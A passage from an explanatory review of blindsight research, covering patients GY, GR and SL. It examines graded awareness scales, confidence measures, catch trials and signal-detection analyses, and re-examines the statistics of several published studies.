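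Phillips explains the difference as a shift of criterion, with GY demanding more of an experience before he would call it seeing. GY may instead have answered two different questions. A person can be aware that a phone is vibrating in another room without seeing it, and GY might have known that something had happened without having any visual experience. One would also need to know how often he pressed the key under each instruction when no spot appeared, to tell how far he had merely become more willing to press it.

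Stoerig and Barth wanted to know whether GY had simple visual sensations in his blind field, or only conscious knowledge of visual information without sensation. They looked for a stimulus in his intact field that resembled what he experienced in the blind field. This avoids some of the trouble with the word "see", because GY could compare the two experiences without naming either.

Stoerig and Barth showed GY a moving bar in his blind field that differed in contrast from its background. He accepted as a match, in his intact field, a low-contrast moving texture in which a bar became visible only through its motion. He judged orientation and direction of motion about equally well in the two stimuli. The match improved when Stoerig and Barth removed the bar from the middle frames, so that it appeared only at the start and the end and its motion was apparent rather than real. They thought GY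 might be sensing the bar's appearance and disappearance, which would be enough to tell him the direction, rather than the motion itself.

The match is some of the best evidence that GY had visual experience in his blind field. If he had only a hunch about the bar, it would be odd for that hunch to resemble a faint texture more than a bright bar, and odder still for the resemblance to improve when a few frames were removed. But the similar scores also fit the possibility that GY had no sensation in his blind field and chose the stimulus in his sighted field that gave him about as much information. A faint texture gives an observer a direction and an orientation and little else, which may be all GY knew about the bar.

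### Is type 2 experience visual?

In another matching experiment, by Morland and colleagues in 1999, GY's remarks gave less support to the idea that he had visual experience. He adjusted a stimulus in his blind field until it matched one in his intact field, and for wavelength and speed he was almost as accurate as a person with normal sight. He could not match luminance, the physical intensity of the light, between the two fields, although he could match it within the blind field. When the experimenters asked whether red and green looked the same on both sides, he replied, "Nothing is the same; I just know I can do this match."

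In *What is it like to have type-2 blindsight?* (2015), Kentridge uses this remark to argue that GY was not comparing two experiences of the same kind. He suggests that a patient who reports awareness after a forced choice may have only a "feeling of knowing", a sense that the answer was more than a guess. This could resemble the confidence people sometimes have that they know a name before they can recall it. He also warns that patients' reports may depend on how they understand their condition and what they think the experimenter expects.

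Kentridge grants that the experience may involve more than a feeling of knowing. He mainly argues that the abilities that survive in type 1 blindsight are too strange to produce anything like ordinary sight if they became conscious. DB could tell an X from an O but not a triangle pointing up from one pointing down. The two triangles consist of lines in the same three orientations, so DB seems to have detected the lines without combining them into a shape. DB also matched coloured patches only by the wavelengths of their light, whereas even people left colour-blind by cortical damage respond to the contrast between a patch and its background.

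Motion vision was similarly strange. Patients could not identify the overall direction of a field of briefly appearing dots at all, though people with normal sight do so effortlessly. In another test, a black bar on a grey background grew upwards. If the added piece was white, the patients reported downward motion, whereas a normal observer sees the bar extend upwards. They were probably responding to changes of light and dark over time without tracking the position of any object. Kentridge says he cannot imagine what an experience based on such processes would be like, and concludes that the case for assuming it is like vision is weak.

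The argument counts against the idea that blindsight is ordinary sight at lower contrast. It is weaker against Phillips's version of the degraded-vision hypothesis, because he also thinks that shape, objects and colour are missing from GY's blind field. Kentridge and Phillips largely agree on what the patients can do, but disagree on whether an experience so poor in content should be called "visual". One could call it visual because a visual stimulus causes it, but Kentridge regards this as a definition with no evidence behind it. One could also call it visual because it arises in visual areas of the brain. Against this, Kentridge cites experiments in which researchers rerouted signals from a ferret's eye to its auditory cortex soon after birth. The animals still treated those signals as visual, so the area of cortex involved does not settle whether an experience is visual.

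Alan Cowey proposed in 2004 that patients might learn from cues such as their own eye movements. A flash in the blind field might set off a small involuntary eye movement, which the patient could feel without any visual sensation. Over thousands of trials, a patient could learn that this movement goes with a stimulus, and perhaps that a movement to the right goes with a stimulus further to the right. On this account, the patient is conscious of a bodily effect of the stimulus, while the visual processing behind it remains unconscious.

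An eye-movement cue would explain why EY had a better idea of where the light was than of what it was. It fits DB less well, because he reached for lights much more accurately than he looked towards them, so his eye movements were probably not his main guide. DB also described feelings in the first paper about him, before he had spent years in laboratories. In GY's 1997 tests, the experimenters discarded trials on which they detected a rapid eye movement, but GY still reported awareness on most trials at his best positions. They might have missed smaller movements or changes in the pupil. The account would gain support if a patient's reports of awareness varied with such movements from trial to trial while the stimulus stayed the same.

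Non-visual feelings would still matter to the debate about unconscious vision. If GY picked the right interval because he felt something happen in it, he had some kind of awareness when he picked it. To treat such trials as evidence of unconscious vision, a researcher would have to show that the feeling was a by-product of the visual processing, as the eye-movement account holds, or that it did not influence the answer.

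### How Ramsøy and Overgaard built the scale

Zeki and ffytche designed their rating scale for GY. Overgaard and colleagues note that its levels lacked the kind of empirical basis that Ramsøy and Overgaard sought for the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), published in 2004. To develop the PAS, Ramsøy and Overgaard showed healthy participants triangles, circles and squares for 16 to 192 milliseconds and had them devise their own ratings of how clear the experience was. All the participants chose a scale with several points over a division into seen and unseen, and they generally agreed on four labels.

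| PAS level | Subjects' label | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not seen | The subject saw nothing |
| 1 | Weak glimpse | Something was there, but the subject had no idea what |
| 2 | Almost clear image | The subject thinks they know what it was |
| 3 | Clear image | The subject saw the figure clearly |

Participants in later PAS experiments are given the levels instead of inventing their own, so they need training. They practise with the stimuli and discuss with the experimenter what each level means. The blindsight patient GR went through many such sessions before her test. Without training, one person might use "weak glimpse" for an extremely faint shape and another for a vague sense that the screen had changed. However, the discussion could also let the experimenter influence the answers.

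The scale's wording has changed over time. Kiefer and Kammer (2024), in *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, give a version numbered from 1 to 4, whose lowest level reads "I do not see the stimulus at all". Phillips gives the lowest level as "no experience". The two are equivalent for a healthy person looking at a circle, but a patient who feels that something happened without seeing anything could truthfully choose only the first. Researchers comparing blindsight studies therefore have to check which wording the patients read. The Sensation Awareness Scale, devised for a later group of patients, addresses this with an added level for having felt something.

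Subjects in the early studies responded faster and more accurately when they gave a higher rating. Overgaard and colleagues treat this as support for the scale, but part of the relation comes from how the ratings are worded. A person who chooses "almost clear image" is claiming to have a good idea of what the figure was, and people who claim this are usually right. The relation is more informative at the bottom of the scale, because a subject who reports a weak glimpse is supposed to have no idea which figure appeared.

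The four levels also form a single scale from seeing nothing to seeing a clear image. Kiefer and Kammer point out that a stimulus followed by a masking pattern can look as if it moves, rotates or expands, and that one scale of clarity may not capture this. The same problem arises with GY, who under the right conditions was absolutely sure that something had happened but could describe no object. That may be a strong experience with very little content, yet on the PAS it would get the same rating as a faint impression of a triangle.

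### Confidence, bets and visibility

In a confidence rating, subjects report how sure they are that their answer was right. In post-decision wagering, they bet on the answer and win or lose money or points. Kiefer and Kammer classify both as measures of how people judge their own decisions, whereas on the PAS, subjects report what the experience was like.

GY's performance in a 1996 study shows how the measures can disagree. He distinguished a still pattern of stripes from an oscillating one very accurately and was confident in his answers. When the experimenters asked why, he said that he had imagined flicker but had not seen it. He would have scored high on a confidence scale and might have placed large bets, but could have chosen a low level on the PAS. Conversely, someone may see a smudge distinctly but have no confidence about which letter it was.

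How much a subject bets also depends on how they feel about losing. A cautious person may bet little on an answer that is probably right, as Phillips points out about GY's wagers. Subjects stake nothing on a PAS rating, which avoids this problem but gives them less reason to rate carefully.

Sandberg and colleagues compared the three measures in healthy people who had to identify one of four shapes, shown for 12 durations from 16 to 192 milliseconds and followed by a mask. In a reanalysis of the data that Kiefer and Kammer describe, accuracy rose at shorter durations than the ratings did, and the gap was largest for the PAS, even though that scale should pick up the faintest experiences. The gap does not show that people identified shapes they had not experienced at all. The analysis placed each threshold where the curve rises most steeply, somewhere in its middle, and the middle of the PAS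 is already well above "not seen". A subject could therefore have reported glimpses at the short durations and still have had a late threshold.

### Why a graded scale yields more reports of experience

A patient may answer "not seen" to a binary question and later choose "weak glimpse" for the same stimulus. The simplest explanation is that the patient had a faint experience both times, but the binary question offered no option for reporting it, so the patient chose "not seen". If so, the PAS is the more sensitive instrument, which is how Overgaard and colleagues understand it.

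The scale may also lower a patient's criterion for reporting experience. Three of its four levels count as some experience, and people tend to spread their answers over the available options. A patient who chose 0 on every trial might also feel unhelpful. Patients might therefore start to report a glimpse when an internal response is too weak to have prompted a "yes" before, whether or not they experience anything.

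The patient may also be answering a new question or have changed through practice. A weak glimpse means that something was there but the subject had no idea what, which is close to Weiskrantz's description of type 2 blindsight. Patients with non-visual feelings might choose this level because it is the nearest one available, and a researcher would then count the feelings as vision. Training might also teach patients to attend to something they had ignored, or produce a new experience. Rating a stimulus can itself affect how people process it. Kiefer and Kammer cite experiments in which priming, the influence of one stimulus on the response to the next, disappeared once subjects also had to rate visibility. They attribute this to the attention that rating requires.

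Catch trials help separate some of these explanations. Suppose a subject with a d′ of 1.5 has a criterion of 2.5 for "seen" and then switches to the PAS. Reports of a glimpse or better could rise for more than one reason.

| How the subject answers | Reports per 100 stimuli | Reports per 100 catch trials | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seen" on the binary question | 16 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| PAS, with the lowest boundary at 1 | 69 | 16 | 1.5 |
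| PAS, with a glimpse reported at random on half of the old "not seen" trials | 58 | 50 | 0.2 |
| PAS, with more reports but no more false alarms | 69 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

A subject who reports glimpses at random does so almost as often on catch trials, which have no stimulus, as on trials with one, and the researcher can dismiss the extra reports. If reports rise on both kinds of trial and d′ stays at 1.5, the scale has lowered the signal strength at which the patient reports a glimpse. This would happen if the patient had either started to report a faint experience or become more willing to say "glimpse" on a hunch. Catch trials cannot separate these two cases, because they show how well the reports follow the stimulus, and a hunch can follow it as well as an experience does.

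A rise in d′ points to a different kind of change. The patient may have improved with practice or begun to use information that didn't affect the binary answers. The scale may also have made the patient's criterion more stable. If GY's criterion varied as much as in the earlier example, a true d′ of 1.5 would be measured as 1.06 on the binary question. Discussing the levels with an experimenter might bring the measured value back towards 1.5, but could not raise it to 3. Establishing any of this would require many catch trials, since a patient who gives no false alarms on 30 of them might still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent.

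### Accuracy at level 0

Another check is the patient's accuracy on trials rated 0. If the graded scale records all of the patient's experience, and the patient's answers depend entirely on that experience, we might expect accuracy on these trials to fall to chance. If it stays above chance, one might conclude that some of the vision is unconscious.

High accuracy at level 0, however, may mean only that the scale's lowest boundary is still too high. In the earlier example, a subject judges whether a line is horizontal or vertical from two channels, each with a d′ of 1.5. If the subject reports a glimpse whenever either channel's response exceeds 1, they will report one on 74 of 100 stimulus trials and 29 of 100 catch trials, which is already a liberal use of the scale. On the 26 stimulus trials rated 0, the subject is still right about 75 percent of the time, because the correct channel usually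 gives the stronger of two weak responses.

DB's way of telling red from green suggests another way the same result could arise. Suppose green gives a patient a feeling on 80 percent of trials and red never does, and the patient answers "green" after a feeling and "red" otherwise. In 100 trials, half with each colour, 60 will produce no feeling. Red is the right answer on 50 of those 60, so the patient is right on about 83 percent of the trials without a feeling. This requires no unconscious perception of red, because the lack of a feeling is itself evidence that the colour was red. A researcher can guard against this by using stimuli that are equally likely to produce an experience.

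Chance accuracy at level 0 would be more revealing, because it would mean that when the patient reported no experience, the patient also had no information to guide the guess, as far as the task could detect. There would then be no above-chance performance for unconscious vision to explain. But if only a dozen trials are rated 0, accuracy can come out near chance even for someone who would be right 75 percent of the time in the long run.

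In the masking studies of healthy people that Kiefer and Kammer review, subjects who reported a glimpse consistently did better than chance, but those who chose the lowest level of the PAS beat chance only under certain masking conditions. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy at that level for each patient and each task, because choosing it does not always mean that a person has no usable information.

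Accuracy at level 0 also cannot show what the patient experienced before learning the scale. If training made an unconscious process conscious, a trained patient could score at chance at level 0 even though the earlier guesses had been unconscious. Asking the binary question again after the PAS would help. If the patient goes back to saying "not seen" and accuracy hardly changes, the PAS question probably produced the extra reports. If the patient now says "seen" to stimuli previously reported as "not seen", training may have changed either the experience or the patient's idea of what counts as seeing. Testing a second patient who had practised with the binary question for as long would show how much of the change came from practice alone.

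## Patient GR: a graded scale used in blindsight, 2008

Overgaard and colleagues were the first to use the PAS with a blindsight patient, a woman known as GR. They gave her the same task twice, once with a binary question about awareness and once with the scale. She seemed to have blindsight when they used the binary question, but weak conscious vision when they used the scale. Phillips (2020), in *Making sense of blindsense*, cites her as evidence that researchers can miss conscious vision when they use binary tasks.

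GR, a 31-year-old woman, had intermittent headaches for two or three months, then suddenly had a severe one and lost sight in the right part of her visual field. A CT scan showed bleeding in the front part of the left occipital lobe. The blood came from malformed vessels, which her doctors then blocked. A scan about a week and a half later showed that she had lost tissue in the left occipital cortex. In rehabilitation she slowly recovered from everything except the loss of vision. Her eyes were healthy, and she was judged "cortically blind" in the upper right quarter of the visual field. She had been in rehabilitation for only about three weeks at the time of the experiments, whereas GY had lived with his injury for decades.

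### Letters, then shapes

The first experiment mapped the blind area. GR looked at a cross on a black screen while a letter appeared at one of 50 locations, and she pressed a key if she saw it. A letter appeared three times at each location, once each for 60, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. She missed nearly all the letters in the upper right quarter. She responded once at each of two locations at the edge of the blind area. Overgaard and colleagues chose 11 locations in that quarter where she had responded once or never, and compared them with 11 in the upper left quarter, where her vision was intact.

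In the second experiment, a white triangle, circle or square appeared, followed by a masking pattern for one second. GR reported whether she had consciously seen the figure and chose which of the three it was, so guessing would give 33 percent correct. In each part of the field, one figure appeared at each of the 11 locations for each of the three durations, giving 33 trials.

| Field and report | Trials | Correct | Accuracy |
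|---|---|---|---|
| Blind field, "seen" | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Blind field, "unseen" | 26 | 12 | 46% |
| Intact field, "seen" | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Intact field, "unseen" | 6 | 2 | 33% |

In the intact field, GR's reports predicted whether she was right. If the two were unrelated, the probability of finding a relation at least this strong by chance (the p-value) would be 0.0003. In the blind field, the p-value was 0.1, above the usual limit of 0.05. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that awareness and accuracy were unrelated in the blind field, and that GR met Weiskrantz's definition of blindsight.

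### The same shapes on a four-level scale

The third experiment repeated the second with the PAS in place of the binary question. GR had practised with the scale beforehand and said it matched her experiences better than "seen" and "unseen" did. She never chose "not seen" in her intact field. She reported many more vague experiences in the blind field than in the intact one, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, a later paper by Overgaard and Mogensen. In both fields, she answered correctly more often when she rated her experience as clearer (p < 0.001 in the intact field, p < 0.002 in the blind field).

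Overgaard and colleagues then reduced the four levels to two to find out where GR had drawn the line between "seen" and "unseen". When they counted only a clear image as seen, her right and wrong answers followed almost the same pattern as in the binary experiment. When they also counted an almost clear image, the ratings strongly predicted her accuracy in the blind field (p = 0.0004). They inferred that GR had set her criterion too high in the binary experiment, saying "seen" only when she had a clear image and "unseen" for some figures she saw less clearly.

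The results of the binary experiment are compatible with this, since a few unreported experiences would be enough to account for GR's score. If she had an almost clear image on 5 of her 26 "unseen" trials and guessed on the other 21, she would get those 5 right and a third of the guesses, or 7. The total is 12, the number of correct answers she actually gave.

The re-cutting is weaker evidence about what GR experienced in the binary experiment, because it compares two separate sets of trials. If she had experienced nothing on her "unseen" trials, and had then learned from the practice sessions to notice something in the blind field, comparing clear images with the rest could still give the same pattern as before. The cut that gave p = 0.0004 was one of three possible cuts, but multiplying that value by three to correct for this still leaves it far below 0.05.

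The position of the cut matters more, because it separates the figures GR thought she knew from those she had no idea about. The result therefore shows that she could tell fairly well when she knew the answer, which someone guessing throughout could not have done. It is much less informative about whether her weak glimpses were real.

### Did GR have blindsight to begin with?

Blindsight requires above-chance performance when the patient denies awareness. On the trials that GR called "unseen", she was right 12 times out of 26, or 46 percent. Chance was 33 percent, and someone guessing at random would do at least this well about 12 percent of the time. She would have needed 14 correct answers to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With so few trials, her true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 29 to 65 percent.

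*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* says that GR reported correctly on stimuli in the upper right quarter more often than chance. This is true across all 33 trials, since a guesser would get 18 or more right only about 1 percent of the time. But those trials include seven figures she said she had seen. Without those seven, there is no good evidence that she could identify figures she denied seeing.

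The original diagnosis rested instead on the lack of a significant relation between GR's reports and her accuracy, which is also weak evidence. In the blind field, she was right on 86 percent of the "seen" trials and 46 percent of the "unseen" ones, a large difference in the expected direction. If those were her true rates, an experiment with 7 "seen" trials and 26 "unseen" ones would yield a significant difference only about 40 percent of the time. Phillips objects to a similar inference about another patient, writing that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The researchers who tested her had concluded that she was not sensitive to the stimulus because her performance did not differ significantly between catch trials and trials with a stimulus.

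So the contrast between the two experiments may be smaller than it looks. GR's awareness may have been related to her accuracy in both, with the relation reaching significance only in the second. If so, she was never a good example of unconscious vision, and therefore cannot be an example of apparently unconscious vision that turned out to be conscious.

A similar problem affects the claim that her blindsight disappeared with the PAS. Overgaard and Mogensen write in *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* that all her above-chance accuracy then seemed to depend on vague but conscious vision. Establishing that would require many trials rated "not seen" on which she was at chance, but there were only 33 trials for all four levels. If she had rated 16 of them "not seen" and could really identify half of those figures, she would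 still have failed to beat chance significantly about 60 percent of the time.

### Eleven locations and three durations

Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, criticise Overgaard and colleagues for using a small number of trials and spreading them over 11 locations and three durations. GR's "unseen" answers might have come from short displays at locations where her vision was worst, and her "seen" answers from long displays at locations where it was better preserved. They also point out that identifying letters or geometrical figures is an unusual task for blindsight patients, whom researchers more often test on features such as orientation, colour and motion.

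A patchy visual field could explain much of GR's performance. Suppose she saw the figure normally on 9 of the 33 trials, because some sight remained at the edge of the blind area or because she had moved her eyes, and saw nothing on the other 24. She would get the 9 right, plus 8 of the 24 by guessing, for a total of 17, which is close to the 18 she actually got. Her reports would then predict her accuracy very well, even though she had neither unconscious vision nor degraded vision in the blind area itself.

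The first experiment makes such a patchwork less likely, since GR responded to no more than one of the three letters shown at each of the 11 locations. But with only three letters per location, she would have had a 50% chance of responding to one or none even where she could see half of the letters. An all-or-nothing patchwork also doesn't explain the vague experiences she reported on the PAS. Vision that faded gradually towards the edge of the blind area would explain them as weak but ordinary sight.

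Mixing strong and weak displays would be a further problem even if GR's whole upper right quarter were equally damaged. A figure that stays on the screen for a second may produce both a clearer experience and a better unconscious guess than one that lasts 60 milliseconds. Ratings and accuracy would then rise together even if the experience played no part in the answer. To rule this out, an experimenter has to keep the display the same and see whether accuracy still varies with the rating.

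Overgaard and colleagues found no significant effect of duration in the binary experiment, which counts somewhat against this explanation. It also counts against eye movements, because the eyes can reach a figure shown for 500 or 1,000 milliseconds but not one shown for 60. However, each duration had only 11 trials in the blind field, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The paper describes no eye tracking, and Overgaard and colleagues mention eye movements as a possible reason for the two responses at the edge of the blind area.

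The scans do not establish how much of V1 GR had lost. CT showed missing tissue in the left occipital cortex, but the study includes no detailed map of the lesion against her visual field. Phillips calls careful mapping essential in blindsight research because islands of cortex may be spared. If part of V1 still served the upper right quarter of GR's visual field, her glimpses may have depended on the normal visual pathway. They would then be a poor guide to what GY or DB experienced.

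### What else changed between the experiments

GR answered the binary question first, then trained on the PAS and used it. Overgaard and colleagues did not return to the binary question afterwards, so the effect of the scale cannot be separated from the effects of practice and time. Vision can improve in the first weeks and months after a brain injury, and GR's injury was recent. Overgaard and colleagues judged that her performance had stabilised before the tests, and when they telephoned a year later her condition had not changed. A telephone interview would probably reveal whether a quarter of the visual field had come back, but it might well miss a slight gain in her ability to notice a white square.

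GR's intact field offers a partial check on this, because it had no damage to recover from. There she called 6 of 33 figures "unseen" with the binary question and none of 33 "not seen" with the PAS, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. She identified just 2 of the 6 "unseen" figures, which is what guessing would give, but she may have noticed that something had appeared without seeing which figure it was. Only the PAS has a level for that. This fits Overgaard's view that a binary question hides weak experiences, and it suggests that GR's reports could have changed without any recovery of the damaged cortex. Practice with brief, masked figures could still have helped her in both fields.

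Healthy people have shown a similar pattern, which in their case cannot be explained by recovery from brain damage. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes an earlier experiment that compared the two kinds of report. Participants did better than chance on stimuli they called unseen in a binary report, but not on stimuli they rated "not seen" on the PAS.

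The order of the questions may also have affected GR's ratings, and the paper describes that order inconsistently. According to its summary of the second experiment, GR named the figure and then reported whether she saw it, but according to the methods section, she reported first. For the third experiment, the methods section places the PAS on the second screen. If GR rated her experience before naming the figure in one experiment and after naming it in the other, she could have based the ratings she gave after naming partly on how sure she felt of her answer. Those ratings would then match her accuracy more closely, even if what she saw was the same.

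There were no catch trials either. A figure appeared on all 150 trials in each experiment, so nobody knows how often GR would have reported a weak glimpse of an empty screen. Her ratings predicted her accuracy, so she was not choosing among the levels at random. But that is mainly evidence that she used the upper levels meaningfully. Many of her weak glimpses could still have been hunches, or answers she gave out of politeness because the option was offered.

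### Were the experiences visual?

Some philosophers who accept GR's ratings deny that they describe conscious vision. In *Are There Unconscious Perceptual Processes?*, Brogaard (2011) argues against the study that GR was fully unconscious of the stimuli she identified correctly. Overgaard and Grünbaum reply in *Consciousness and modality* that the evidence goes against Brogaard's claim and that she uses the wrong criteria for deciding whether an experience is visual. Brogaard and Gatzia have since extended the argument to other graded and alternative measures, which they say detect real but non-perceptual awareness.

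This is plausible for the weak glimpses, since "something was there" could describe a non-visual feeling, but it is much less plausible for an "almost clear image". GR had a lower level available for such feelings, and when she chose the higher ones she was usually right. The simplest explanation is that she saw the figure on those trials, though perhaps poorly. Brogaard could accept this and say that such trials are not blindsight. The disagreement would then concern only the two lowest levels, for which GR's 33 trials provide the least evidence.

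Overgaard later took a less one-sided position. In *Reconciling current approaches to blindsight*, he and Mogensen find that neither unconscious vision nor degraded vision can easily explain all the evidence. In *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, they suggest that prompting, forced guessing and the absence of distractions can strengthen visual information that is too weak to use in daily life. They think the clarity of an experience depends on how available such information is for action. If they are right, GR's long training may have helped produce the experiences that the scale recorded, and she may have had fainter ones, or none, when she first answered "unseen".

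Even if GR had hidden experiences from the start, that would not mean GY had them too. GR's binary question asked whether she had *consciously seen* the figure, and she could honestly say no after a vague glimpse. GY's four-key task was also binary, but it already asked for the faint impressions that GR could report only on the PAS. To find out whether a graded scale reveals experience in a patient who clearly has blindsight, researchers first need above-chance accuracy on many trials without reported awareness, with the stimulus always shown in the same place and for the same length of time. Mazzi and colleagues designed their own experiments with a patient known as SL to meet those conditions.

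## Patient SL and a group of seventeen patients, 2016–2019

SL lost the right half of her visual field to a stroke more than five years before Mazzi and colleagues tested her in 2014, at age 45. Her lesion was much better documented than GR's. Scans showed that the stroke had destroyed all of V1 in her left hemisphere and that visual stimuli produced no activity there. Magnetic pulses over a working V1 usually make people see brief flashes, but strong pulses over SL's left V1 produced no visual experience.

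Mazzi and colleagues showed every stimulus for 72 milliseconds at the same place, 12 degrees to the right of the point SL was looking at and 7 degrees above it. An infrared camera monitored her eyes. They tested five features on five different days: the orientation of a patch of stripes (vertical or horizontal), the colour of a disc (red or green), its contrast (lighter or darker than the background), the direction of apparent motion in stripes (up or down), and the direction of real motion of a single bar (up or down). SL had 320 trials with each feature, whereas GR had 33 in total. On each trial SL picked one of the two answers, guessing if necessary, and then reported whether she had perceived the feature or guessed.

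SL said she had guessed on more than 98 percent of trials for orientation, colour and apparent motion, on 90 percent of those with a moving bar, and on 56 percent of those with a light or dark disc. Her guesses were better than chance for every feature except apparent motion, so Mazzi and colleagues classed her as having type 1 blindsight.

The effects were small, and the one for real motion is doubtful. Random guessing would produce a score at least as good as SL's about 4 percent of the time, which is weak evidence when five features are tested. The result for colour is much stronger, since random guessing would produce it far less than once in 1,000 attempts.

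### The same stimuli on the PAS

Mazzi and colleagues then trained SL on the PAS, interrupting her often to discuss her ratings, and repeated the test with the scale in place of the binary question. They also added 160 catch trials per feature and 320 trials with stimuli meant to be so hard that even healthy people would perform at chance. The table gives SL's accuracy with the original stimuli. The numbers of trials, in brackets, are calculated from the published percentages.

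| Feature | Binary report, "guessed" | PAS level 0 | PAS level 1 | PAS level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 56.9% (316) | 55.1% (126) | 53.3% (194) | none |
| Colour | 60.4% (318) | 50.2% (133) | 51.2% (187) | none |
| Contrast | 61.0% (180) | too few (3) | 65.5% (145) | 76.8% (172) |
| Apparent motion | 53.3% (315) | 52.8% (191) | 48.4% (126) | too few (3) |
| Real motion | 55.3% (288) | 47.4% (107) | 50.6% (213) | none |

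SL never chose level 3 on the graded scale. At level 0, she was not significantly better than chance on any feature that had enough trials to test. She beat chance only on contrast, at levels 1 and 2. Averaged over the five features, she reported awareness on 11.4 percent of trials with the binary question and 65.0 percent with the graded scale.

Mazzi and colleagues concluded that SL had never had blindsight. They argue that her vision was conscious but degraded, and that she had set her threshold for "seen" so high that she counted weak experiences as guesses. They recommend graded scales for all such patients, because a binary question can lead to misdiagnosis.

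### Did SL's correct guesses depend on awareness?

SL's results would support that conclusion only if, for at least one feature, she performed at chance when she reported no experience and above chance when she reported some experience. She did not show this pattern on any of the five features. On four, she was no better than chance at any awareness level, and on contrast she almost never chose level 0 (no experience).

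Colour is the clearest example. SL had picked the right colour on 60.4 percent of the trials she called guesses, but in the PAS experiment she was right on only about 51 percent of all trials. A drop this large would occur by chance between 1 and 2 percent of the time. Her ability to identify colours had disappeared, so the experiment could not test whether it depended on awareness. If faint experiences had guided her earlier answers, she should have done better than chance on the 187 trials on which she now reported such a glimpse, but she did not. With that many trials, a true accuracy of 60 percent would have reached significance almost nine times in ten.

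It is unclear why the ability disappeared. In the binary experiment, every trial had a stimulus that a healthy person could easily identify. In the PAS experiment, 60 percent of the trials had either no stimulus or one of the harder ones, which might have discouraged SL from trying. Her accuracy for contrast rose slightly, from 67.5 to 71.6 percent over all trials, so she hadn't lost interest in every session. The priming experiments mentioned earlier suggest that rating visibility can disrupt unconscious processing, but SL had also given a report after every trial in the binary experiment.

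For orientation, it isn't clear that anything changed. SL's overall accuracy was 56.9 percent on the guessed trials and 54.0 percent in the PAS experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At level 0 she got 55.1 percent right. If her true accuracy there had still been 56.9 percent, a test with about 126 trials would have reached significance only a little over 40 percent of the time. So SL may still have been discriminating orientation without awareness, just as before. Some of the published p-values are also wrong. For colour at level 0, Mazzi and colleagues give p = 0.177, but 50.2 percent correct on 133 trials gives about 0.5. Correcting them doesn't change which results are significant.

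The results for contrast fit the degraded-vision reading best. In the binary experiment SL called 44 percent of the discs "seen" and was right about 76 percent of them. On the PAS she gave 54 percent a rating of 2 and was right about 77 percent. The trials she had called guesses seem to correspond to the "brief glimpse" trials, on which her accuracy was a little higher (65.5 against 61.0 percent). She seems to have had some experience of the disc on nearly all trials, including those she had called guesses, and to have been right more often when she experienced it more clearly.

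But the binary question was about the feature, whereas the PAS was about her visual experience of the stimulus, so "guessed" had never meant that she experienced nothing. A person who notices a disc without seeing whether it is light or dark can truthfully answer "guessed" to one and "brief glimpse" to the other. Much of the rise from 11.4 to 65.0 percent could come from this change of question, without any change in SL's threshold. Part of the dissociation also remains in the "brief glimpse" trials. If SL used that level as Ramsøy and Overgaard define it, she had no idea whether the disc was light or dark on these trials, yet she was right on 65.5 percent of them. She would then have been aware of the disc but not of the feature she was discriminating, which is close to type 2 blindsight. If she did have some idea of the feature, she was using the level more loosely than its definition allows.

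### Detecting a stimulus without identifying it

The catch trials make SL's glimpses much more credible than GR's. In the orientation session she reported a glimpse on 60.5 percent of the trials with a patch of stripes and on only 1.25 percent of the catch trials, or 2 out of 160. The formula for sensitivity then gives

d′ = z(0.605) − z(0.0125) = 0.27 + 2.24 = 2.51.

The criterion is

c = −[z(0.605) + z(0.0125)]/2 = −[0.27 − 2.24]/2 = +0.99.

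By the usual convention, a positive value means that SL was reluctant to report an experience. Mazzi and colleagues obtained the same number but described it as a bias towards reporting one, and warned that it might make her results less reliable. An unbiased observer with the same sensitivity would have reported a glimpse on about 90 percent of the trials with a patch and about 10 percent of the catch trials. So SL was still conservative after her training on the PAS, and many of her level-0 trials probably involved a fairly strong internal response.

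The results below for the other features are recalculated from their hit and false-alarm rates, with levels 1 and 2 both counted as reports of experience.

| Feature | Reports per 100 stimuli | Reports per 100 catch trials | d′ | c | Feature identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 60.5 | 1.3 | 2.51 | +0.99 | 54.0% |
| Colour | 58.4 | 5.6 | 1.80 | +0.69 | 50.7% |
| Contrast | 99.1 | 30.0 | 2.87 | −0.91 | 71.6% |
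| Apparent motion | 40.4 | 19.4 | 0.62 | +0.55 | 51.1% |
| Real motion | 66.7 | 3.1 | 2.29 | +0.72 | 49.6% |

Mazzi and colleagues give a d′ of only 1.31 for real motion, which does not follow from the rates they report. It is close to the value obtained by mistakenly using the false-alarm rate from the apparent-motion session.

SL was least strict in reporting awareness when tested on contrast, the feature that best supports the study's conclusion. She reported some experience on 48 of the 160 catch trials in the contrast session, so some of her level-1 ratings of real discs may not have been responses to the disc. Her level-2 ratings are more trustworthy, since the published figures imply that she hardly ever gave one on a catch trial.

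With orientation, colour and real motion, SL could tell very well that something had appeared but could not say which of the two stimuli it was. The two-channel model from the opening section can produce this result. If both channels respond equally to horizontal and vertical stripes, a strong response in either one indicates that there is a patch, but comparing them does not reveal its orientation. Her reports therefore carried information about the stimulus, but not the information that the forced choice required.

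SL seems to have responded more to a change of brightness than to colour. She reported a glimpse of 58 percent of the original coloured discs, which were as bright as the background. The harder coloured discs were nearly black on the same background. Healthy people did no better than chance at telling their colours apart, but SL reported a glimpse of 92 percent of them. With light and dark discs that differed from the background by only about 3 percent, she reported a glimpse of 21 percent, a lower rate than on the catch trials.

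Brightness alone cannot explain her performance, because she detected the coarse striped patches well even though their average brightness matched the background. For the same reason, scattered light is unlikely to explain her detection of those patches. It is harder to rule out for contrast, where she answered "lighter" or "darker", although discs this dim would scatter little light.

SL's accuracy for contrast probably reflects some access to whether the disc was light or dark. If she had instead answered from the strength of a feeling, as DB did, for example saying "dark" after a strong one and "light" otherwise, she should have favoured "light" on catch trials, when she often had no feeling. Mazzi and colleagues found no significant preference for either answer on those trials. The light and dark discs also differed from the background by equal amounts.

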